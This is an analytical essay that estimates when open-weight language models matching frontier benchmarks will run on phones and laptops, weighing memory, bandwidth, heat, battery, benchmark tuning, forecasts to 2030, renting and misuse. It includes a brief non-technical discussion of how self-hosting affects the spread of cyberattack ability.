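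A newer pair of models fits the law better. K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, scored slightly higher on an independent index in November 2026 than Gemma 4 31B, which Google had released less than eight months earlier. Going by their names, K2 Horizon has about a quarter as many parameters, but vLLM's *K2-Horizon-7B* lists 9 billion stored parameters, which makes the model about 3.4 times smaller than Gemma. The law predicts a reduction of up to 4.5 times over the same period.

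Growth this fast can't continue for long. If it continued for two more years, an ability that now takes 8 billion parameters would need only about 70 million. Some of the past growth also came from one-off changes, such as teaching models to reason before they answer.

### The best models for each memory size in late 2026

The table below shows the open-weight models that score highest on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index for four amounts of free memory. The index combines many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* and *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, as they stood in November 2026.

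| Free memory | Typical device | Best model | Size at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 8 GB phone | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 1.9 GB | 242 |
| 8 GB | 12 GB phone | K2 Horizon 7B | 4.5 GB | 263 |
| 16 GB | 24 GB laptop | Qwen 3.8 27B | 13.5 GB | 303 |
| 32 GB | Gaming GPU | Nanbeige 4.3 33B | 16.5 GB | 306 |

Qwen 3.8 27B only just fits in 16 GB. Scale factors raise its 4-bit size to between 14.6 and 18 GB, depending on the format, so the owner would need one of the smaller versions and would have room for only a short conversation. Without it, the best choice for 16 GB would be K2 Horizon 7B, the same as for 8 GB. In the 32 GB row, a model with more than 40 billion parameters might score higher, but the list includes none.

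Newer models have raised scores about as much as more memory has. Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in April, scored 254, and the best model of about that size scored 306 in November. That 52-point gain is larger than the 40-point difference between the 8 GB and 16 GB rows.

The Progress Index pages do not list frontier models, but Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index can be used to compare them with the 27-billion-parameter model. The company switched to harder tests in autumn 2026, so some models have two scores.

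| Model | Released | Earlier version | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | August 2025 | 42 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 51 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 57 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | August 2026 | 52 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 66 | 50 |

The earlier scores for Qwen and Claude come from Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) and from Artificial Analysis (2026). The newer scores come from Artificial Analysis's *Qwen3.8 27B* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place, so the current gap is larger than the table shows.

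On the earlier version, a model that runs on a good laptop matched the best model from eight months before, but was 14 points behind the best model of its own time. The comparison is approximate because the company may have adjusted the tests between January and September.

Phone-sized models are further behind the frontier. K2 Horizon 7B, the best model for a 12 GB phone, scored about the same on the Progress Index as Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. Epoch AI placed the predecessor of that Qwen model just below the frontier of April 2025. K2 Horizon 7B is therefore up to 19 months behind, and it falls short of the frontier of late 2025. This estimate links two different scales, so it could be wrong by several months.

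Scores like these are poor measures of growth rates. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the index between May 2024 and May 2026, and calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. But a score of 20 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 10, and the same Qwen model fell from 52 to 20 when the tests changed.

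### Do the tests flatter small models?

Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Small models gain the most from this because they can't be good at everything. Epoch AI warns that, because of this, the lag in everyday use may be longer than its estimate. Hunyuan-4B scored close to a 20-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond but more than 20 points below it on MMLU-Pro. Tuning to one test would produce this pattern, but it could also come from different test settings, since the scores in Epoch AI's table come from several sources.

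Private tests, whose questions developers can't see, are harder to train for. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2026 by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. This suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Private tests can understate open models' ability, though, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, and faults in a host's software can lower the scores.

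The change to version 5 of the Intelligence Index also suggests that tuning raised the old scores. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 79% as high as Claude Fable 5.1 on the earlier version and scores 40% as high on version 5. Version 5 has nine tests, two of which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes as private. Several of the nine involve long software or business tasks. Harder tests also widen the gaps between models, so the drop doesn't prove that tuning raised the old scores.

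Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 to the open-weight Kimi K3 for daily work, partly because of the software around Fable, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on the benchmarks they chose. Both models are much larger than those that run on phones and laptops.

There is also good evidence that the progress is real. K2 Horizon 7B's lead over Gemma 4 31B appeared in tests that Artificial Analysis ran itself. K2 Horizon 7B's developers also report a score of 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 30.6% for Google's Gemma 4 12B (Hugging Face, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*). Tuning to the benchmark could explain part of a gap that large, but probably not all of it. Frontier developers can also tune their models to benchmarks, so tuning affects the gap between small and frontier models only if small-model developers do more of it.

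Compression adds a smaller bias. Most published scores are probably for models at about 16 bits per weight, while the memory figures assume 4 bits, so a phone owner gets a slightly worse model than the one tested.

### Facts take up parameters

A small model has less room in its parameters for facts, such as the year an obscure company was founded. A model can't work out such a fact the way it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, so the fact has to be in either the parameters or the prompt.

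Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) shows the effect. Two models small enough for a laptop matched versions of GPT-5 on the overall index, but not on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that subtracts points for wrong answers:

| Model | Parameters | Intelligence Index | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 39 | −45 |
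| Qwen 3.5 27B | 27 billion | 42 | −42 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 397 billion | 45 | −30 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | Not published | 42 | −10 |

The two Qwen models belong to the same family, so the 12-point difference between them is probably due mainly to size. The score also depends on whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Developers can train a small model to decline to answer more often, which would raise its score without adding any facts.

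A small model can make up for some missing knowledge by using software that searches the web or files on the device and adds relevant passages to the prompt. On the example phone, 5,000 tokens of passages would take about 5 seconds to read at the NPU's peak speed and add 0.7 GB to a 16-bit KV cache. This works for a single factual question, but it loses the advantage of working offline if the search needs the internet. It also helps less when the model doesn't know enough to realize it should search.

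### Long tasks, and the difference between a GPU and a phone

Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that local models trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points on tool use, long-term planning and long documents. Small errors add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes it 82% of the time.

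Small models have also improved quickly at agent tasks. In April 2026, Qwen 3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index of these tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning. The gains have been weaker at smaller sizes. Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks done by typing commands into a computer, while Towards AI's *TAI #208* gives 18.2% for Gemma 4 12B. The *TAI #208* reviewer would use the 12B model for jobs such as sorting, tagging and transcribing private documents.

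Most of the measurements above come from gaming GPUs, large laptops or data-centre servers. An RTX 5090 moves about 1,800 GB per second to and from memory, 23 times as much as the example phone. It can draw 575 watts, while a phone can give off about 4 watts of heat. These differences matter because the highest scores depend on writing a lot of text. Multiplying the average time by the average speed that Artificial Analysis lists for each task in version 5 of its index gives the number of tokens that Qwen 3.8 27B writes. The last two columns show what it would take for the 8-billion-parameter example to write as much on a hot phone with a 5,000 milliamp-hour battery.

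| Reasoning setting | Score | Tokens per task | Time on the phone | Share of battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 20 | 111,000 | 3.8 hours | 80% |
| Medium | 18 | 88,000 | 3.1 hours | 64% |
| Low | 16 | 80,000 | 2.8 hours | 58% |
| None | 10 | 45,000 | 1.6 hours | 32% |

The phone figures leave out the time and energy needed to read the input, and a smaller model would score lower than Qwen. An RTX 5090 running the full 27-billion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes for the same 111,000 tokens, if its software reached two thirds of the maximum speed its memory allows.

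Skipping the reasoning lowers scores much less on easier work. On the April version of the index, Qwen 3.5 27B scored 42 with reasoning and 37 without. It wrote a quarter as many tokens when it skipped the reasoning.

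## How does each limit change forecasts?

Most forecasts estimate when a model of a given ability will fit in a device's memory. That date depends mostly on memory capacity, while bandwidth, heat and battery limit how much work the model can do once it fits. A 16 GB laptop may be able to hold a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 by early 2029, but would take about half an hour to answer one hard question. People who rent a larger computer, or leave one running at home, avoid most of these limits.

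### What the forecasts assume

In June 2026, Pateder predicted in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that a device with 16 GB of memory would run a model that matches Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks by early 2029. Fable 5, from Anthropic, led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the time. Matching it on real work would take another 6 to 12 months, until mid-2029 to early 2030. Pateder assumes that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months and that laptops don't improve. The forecast is based on the device's memory and none of its other properties.

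In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that by late 2027 a model running on one gaming GPU with 32 GB of memory will match GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up 375 GB at 4 bits each. Osman cites the densing law and expects newer models to need far fewer parameters for the same ability. This forecast is also about memory, but ignoring speed, heat and battery matters little on a gaming GPU. An RTX 5090 has enough bandwidth to write about 90 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model, and it has fans and runs on wall power.

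*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), from Neil Thompson's group at MIT, argues on more theoretical grounds that extra computing power improves models less and less, so "meek" models trained on small budgets eventually come close to the best ones. Thompson's slides of the same name compare two models that both start with a training budget of $1,000 a year. Both gain 2.8-fold a year from better algorithms and 1.4-fold from better chips, but only one model's budget grows, by 3.6-fold a year.

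Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a formula for the gap between two such models. It uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

gap = A × (small model's compute)^−α − A × (big model's compute)^−α

A and α are constants. Fogelson and colleagues say that halving the loss takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes α about 0.15. With Thompson's growth rates, the gap in loss between the two models widens for a little over three years, to 24% of the loss they both started with, then narrows to about 10% by the tenth year.

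However, the big model's loss would by then be only a seventh of the small one's. Mistakes on a task are roughly proportional to loss, so the big model would also make about a seventh as many. This advantage would eventually matter little for tasks where being right 95% of the time is enough, but it would keep growing for tasks that require thousands of steps without a mistake.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between small and large models always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute. They expect small models to catch up in some areas but not others.

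An argument that a model can be trained on a small budget doesn't show that the model would fit on a phone. Fogelson and colleagues extend their framework from training to the computing used to answer questions. Heat creates a gap in this computing between phones and data centres, because the power a phone can sustain has grown by only about 2% a year, while a data centre can add more chips.

### How the forecasts have fared so far

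By one measure, Osman's forecast came true within about two months. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on a 32 GB card, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. The investor Tunguz put that one point above GLM-5.2 and Willison put it one point below, probably because Artificial Analysis has listed GLM-5.2's score as both 51 and 53.

The gap has reopened on harder tests. On version 4.3 of the index, GLM-5.2 scores 34, or 64% of Claude Fable 5.1's 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*. The same share of Fable 5.1's score on version 5 would be 32. On version 5, Qwen 3.8 27B scores 20 and Alibaba's new Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). By this rough conversion, Osman's target is still some way off.

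Pateder's target also changes when the tests are revised. Fable 5 scored 64.9 when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 60 a week later on a revised index. By September it scored 50 on version 4.3, according to a copy of the results in The Code, a newsletter. Pateder's date of early 2029 looked too late on the August 2026 index, where a laptop model was only 8 points behind Fable 5. It looks more reasonable on version 5, where the best small models score about half as much as Fable 5.1.

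Large open-weight models have improved faster than Pateder assumed. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, GLM-5.3 reached 60 on the index in mid-August, two months after Fable 5 came out. But *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests. Using that lag would make the forecast four to six months later, although this delay overlaps with the 6 to 12 months that Pateder already allows for real work.

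Extending past scores in a straight line can also produce badly wrong forecasts. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) half-jokingly extended the trend in the gap between open and closed models and found that it would reach zero on that date, but warned that this was based on only one benchmark. In October, Epoch AI still found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

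### Pateder's case, one limit at a time

Suppose the forecast is right and the model arrives in early 2029. A 16 GB laptop has about 10 GB free. That is enough for a dense model of 16 billion parameters at 4 bits (8 GB), plus 1.5 GB for the KV cache and 0.5 GB for buffers. A forecast that assumed the model could use all 16 GB would be about four months too early at the rate of progress calculated below.

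The table applies the other limits to this model, under the same assumptions as the earlier four-device comparison. The model is twice the size of the 8-billion-parameter example, so it uses about 1 joule per token. The laptop is a 13-inch MacBook Air with today's M5 chip, because Pateder assumes no progress in hardware, and the phone has a 5,000 milliamp-hour battery. The hard question takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

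| Limit | What it affects | 16 GB laptop | 16 GB phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Time for one answer, device cool | 26 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Heat | Time for one answer, device hot | 30 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Heat | Tokens in an hour | 40,000 | 14,000 |
| Battery | Answers on a full charge | 9 | 3 |

The laptop loses only about 14% of its speed to heat. The AI bench's *MacBook Air M5 24 GB* estimates a loss of 15 to 20% after 5 to 10 minutes. Neither figure is a measurement.

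If the 2029 model needed 111,000 tokens per benchmark task, as Qwen 3.8 27B does at its highest reasoning setting, one task would take 2.8 hours on the laptop and use 57% of its battery. On the phone, it would take almost eight hours and use more than one and a half charges. A model can therefore match Fable 5's score on a device but be too slow to be practical there.

Memory capacity and device ownership delay when people get this ability, while bandwidth, heat and battery restrict what they can do with it. A translation or a short email would take a minute or two on a phone or a laptop, but an afternoon of software work would not be practical on the phone.

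### How long until the answer comes faster?

A limit on how fast a device can run models delays when it can run a model of a given ability, rather than ruling it out, because models of a given ability keep shrinking. If GLM-5.3 is about as large as GLM-5.2, Pateder's forecast implies that the number of parameters needed to match Fable 5's score will fall from about 750 billion in August 2026 to 16 billion in early 2029. That is a halving every 5.4 months, slower than the densing law's halving every 3.5 months.

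If the owner wants the 20,000-token answer within 10 minutes, the model must generate 33 tokens per second. At that speed, heat limits the laptop to a model of about 2.6 GB, a third of the original size. At the same rate of progress, a model that small would arrive in late 2029, about nine months later than the original forecast. The phone would need a model of about 1 GB, which would arrive in mid-2030, 16 months later than the original forecast.

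These delays depend heavily on the rate of progress. If each halving took a year, the delay would be 19 months for the laptop and three years for the phone. The phone estimate is optimistic at either rate, because energy per token shrinks less than the model does. A 1 GB model also has little room for facts, so it might match Fable 5's reasoning but not its knowledge.

### Who has 16 GB?

Many laptops have 16 GB of memory, including some that cost less than $500, but even expensive phones often have less. Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra, a 2025 flagship, has 12 GB (*Proactive Computing*, 2026), as does the iPhone 18 Pro.

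By the same calculation as for 12 GB, at most 37% of the phones sold in December 2025 could have had 16 GB, and the real share must be far lower. If 16 GB phones make up 5% of sales in 2026 and gain 5 percentage points a year, and people keep phones for four years, about one phone in eight in use at the end of 2029 would have 16 GB. Pateder's date therefore applies to laptop owners, and most people who own only a phone would have to wait for a smaller model.

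### What short answers already allow

These limits matter less if ordinary tasks don't need a model like Fable 5. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal agent does, such as scheduling, summarizing and calling other programs. It cites a 4-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 on tests of tool use and information search. It concedes that a large gap remains in scientific reasoning, programming from vague instructions and knowledge of the world.

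*Beyond Scaling* gives speeds of 30 to 80 tokens per second on recent chips. A hot phone could sustain 30 tokens per second only with a model of about 2 billion parameters, so this part of the paper's argument applies better to short tasks than to agents that work for hours.

Tunguz tested two local models and a cloud model on 25 tasks from an investor's work, such as researching startups and summarizing articles. A judge model scored them almost identically.

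| Model | Where it ran | Quality (out of 9) | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cloud | 8.0 | 159 | 1.1 s |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Local | 8.0 | 369 | 7.2 s |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Local | 7.9 | 1,143 | 10.0 s |

The judge was another DeepSeek model, which may have favoured the cloud model, and 25 tasks is a small sample. The token counts are more informative because they show that the local models wrote two to seven times as much to reach the same quality. The extra tokens take a few more seconds on a plugged-in computer, but on a phone they also drain the battery and produce heat.

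Better software around the model can also help. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model studies records of a local agent's work and improves the set-up around the local model. The agent then runs without the cloud. Even without the frontier model's help, local set-ups matched or beat cloud models on 4 of 8 benchmarks.

### Three scenarios to 2030

The scenarios below differ in what happens to memory. The third can occur alongside either of the others.

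| Scenario | Typical new phone in 2030 | Binding limit on phones | Binding limit on plugged-in laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory prices fall from 2028 | 12 to 16 GB | Heat | Bandwidth |
| Memory prices stay high | 8 GB | Memory capacity | Memory capacity |
| Sparse models stored in flash spread | 8 to 12 GB, with more flash | Memory capacity at first, then heat | Bandwidth |

If memory prices fall, more phones will be able to hold an 8 GB dense model, but a hot phone will still run it at only 4 tokens per second. Owners would gain more by using the extra memory for longer texts or mixture-of-experts models. Most phones in use would still have been made when memory was expensive, so most people would not benefit until after 2030.

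If memory prices stay high, an 8 GB phone has room for a model of about 3 GB. At the pace implied by Pateder's forecast, a model of that size would reach Fable 5's benchmark level in late 2029, eight months after the 8 GB model. If each halving of model size takes a year instead, the delay would be about 17 months. The smaller model would also run faster and use less energy. High prices would affect laptop owners more, because they could otherwise buy enough memory for a much better model.

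The third scenario has already begun. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, has 35 billion ordinary parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, and another 20.5 billion in a lookup table that can stay in flash. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, explains how the table works:

1. At each token, the software takes the last two tokens and the last three, for example "York City" and "New York City".
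2. A fixed formula turns each of the two groups into eight row numbers in the table.
3. The model reads the 16 rows, each a list of 128 learned numbers, and joins them into one list of 2,048.
4. It uses this list when it works out how the token relates to earlier ones.

The table is 11.5 GB, according to InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026), so the 16 rows come to about 1 KB per token. Even if the device has to read a whole 4 KB storage block for each row, it reads 64 KB per token. The iPhone that Shams tested had to read up to 0.57 GB of experts per token, about 9,000 times as much. Flash is therefore fast enough for this kind of model, and TrendForce expects a surplus of flash in 2027.

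The other 35 billion parameters still need working memory. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* lists 20.5 to 24.7 GB for the 4-bit versions with the table in flash, and 9.8 to 10.8 GB for the 1-bit versions. A 16 GB phone has about 12 GB free, so it could fit only a 1-bit version and still have room for the text being processed. Models compressed that far tend to fail at tool calls. Apple's method, which chooses experts once per request, would ease the memory limit further, but it needs a model designed for it.

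If a phone could hold such a model, with 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits, it would generate about 21 tokens per second when hot. The 20,000-token answer would take 16 minutes instead of 83. Of the three scenarios, only this one makes a phone much more capable without a large loss of speed.

### Renting, or using a computer at home

People can use open-weight models without running them on their own devices, because many companies host these models and charge for each request. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens in one week on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. That figure excludes customers who deal directly with companies such as OpenAI, so it overstates the share of open models in AI use as a whole, but it shows that open models are widely used as a hosted service.

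Renting a large open-weight model is cheap for occasional use. GLM-5.2 costs an average of $0.96 per task in version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index. The $1,999 price of the cheapest MacBook Pro would pay for about 2,080 such tasks, or more than five a day for a year. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst describes finding that new hardware was not the immediate solution, then cutting an agent's cost about 20-fold by switching it to a rented open model.

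A computer at home can also run the model and send the answer to a phone. Osman uses a 9-billion-parameter model this way, through the messaging app Telegram. InsiderLLM measured about 127 tokens per second with Qwen4-35B-A3B on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, and 34 on an RTX 3060, a cheaper card with 12 GB of memory. Dense models are slower. Raschka (2026) reports in *Blog and Notes* that Qwen4 ran 4.8 times as fast as the dense Qwen 3.8 27B on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer.

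The table compares the choices in December 2026 for a 20,000-token answer. The models differ, and the phone's is by far the weakest.

| Where the model runs | Model | Time | Who else can read the text | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium phone | 8-billion-parameter example | 42 minutes | Nobody | Yes |
| Home computer with RTX 3090 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 3 minutes | Possibly the messaging service | No |
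| Rented server | GLM-5.2 | 2 to 3 minutes | The hosting company | No |

A phone's limits have little effect on access to open models for anyone with an internet connection. They matter most to people who need to work offline, who cannot let a company see their text, or who have no computer at home and can't pay for a service.

### Device limits and misuse

Weak devices would slow the spread of dangerous abilities only among people who insist on using their own phone or laptop. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The same sum would pay for about 1,000 index tasks on GLM-5.2. The example phone would take more than five months to do that many with a much worse model, if each task needed as many tokens as Qwen 3.8 27B writes per task.

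The size of the largest models is a more serious obstacle. Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills that the company at first gave only to a few partners. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guesses that a model of that scale has about 8 trillion parameters and would need about 100 data-centre GPUs to run, costing around $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could run such a model than download it, so it would mainly strengthen attackers who are already capable.

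That obstacle shrinks quickly as smaller models catch up. The Interconnects estimate implies about $4 per GPU per hour, so renting the eight GPUs that could comfortably hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits would cost about $33 an hour. A criminal group could afford that today. Companies that host models can refuse suspicious requests, but someone who rents the machines and installs the model themselves can avoid those checks.

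The delay before open-weight developers match a closed model gives more protection than weak devices do. Interconnects puts it at 6 to 18 months and calls it a blessing, because defenders can use the time to repair software. The delay also depends on whether developers keep releasing their best models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes several outcomes it considers plausible for a Chinese model at the level of Mythos, from public release to use only inside laboratories and government ministries. Alibaba, however, released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max in 2026 after withholding those of its earlier Max models.

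A policy that relies on device limits would also have to cover rented GPUs and gaming computers, and it would mostly affect ordinary users. According to Thompson's slides, wide access gives better tools to both poorer countries and cybercriminals. In a scenario from the think tank CFG, small local models take over from 2027, which leads by 2029 either to resilience and wide access or to cyberattacks and a public backlash.

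### Privacy, cost and independence

Privacy is the strongest reason to use a local model. A rented model cannot offer the same guarantee, because the hosting company's computers process the text. Because of device limits, someone who wants to keep medical notes on a phone must accept a small model and slow long answers. Running the model on a home computer keeps most of the privacy and gives much better answers, if the connection to the phone is encrypted.

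Low cost is a weaker argument for running models on one's own device for most people. A model on a device they already own costs only electricity, so it is the cheapest choice for short everyday tasks. Buying a more powerful device just to run models pays off only with heavy use. In 2026 the memory shortage raised the price of new devices while competition made rented open models cheap.

Osman predicts that companies will stop selling tokens below cost and put more restrictions on their cloud models. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it and adapt it to their own work, whatever the provider does later. Osman also points out that a graphics card becomes more useful as models improve, and says this is why he keeps his six-year-old RTX 3090s. In *The LLM Time Machine*, jhammant found that on a Mac with an M5 Max chip, the best local model of April 2026 scored 15 points higher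 on MMLU-Pro than the best of September 2024 and ran at 22 tokens per second, up from 8.

People who run models on their own devices still depend partly on large companies, because few organizations can afford to train these models. An owner can keep an old model forever but needs Alibaba, Google, Z.ai or another developer to release the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability, and predicts that their use will grow mainly in repetitive automation.

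Renting also offers some independence, because several companies can host the same open-weight model and a customer can switch hosts without changing models. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes an industry letter that makes a related argument, that closed models create concentrated points of failure. For a business that mainly fears being locked in to one supplier, open weights matter more than how powerful its employees' laptops are.
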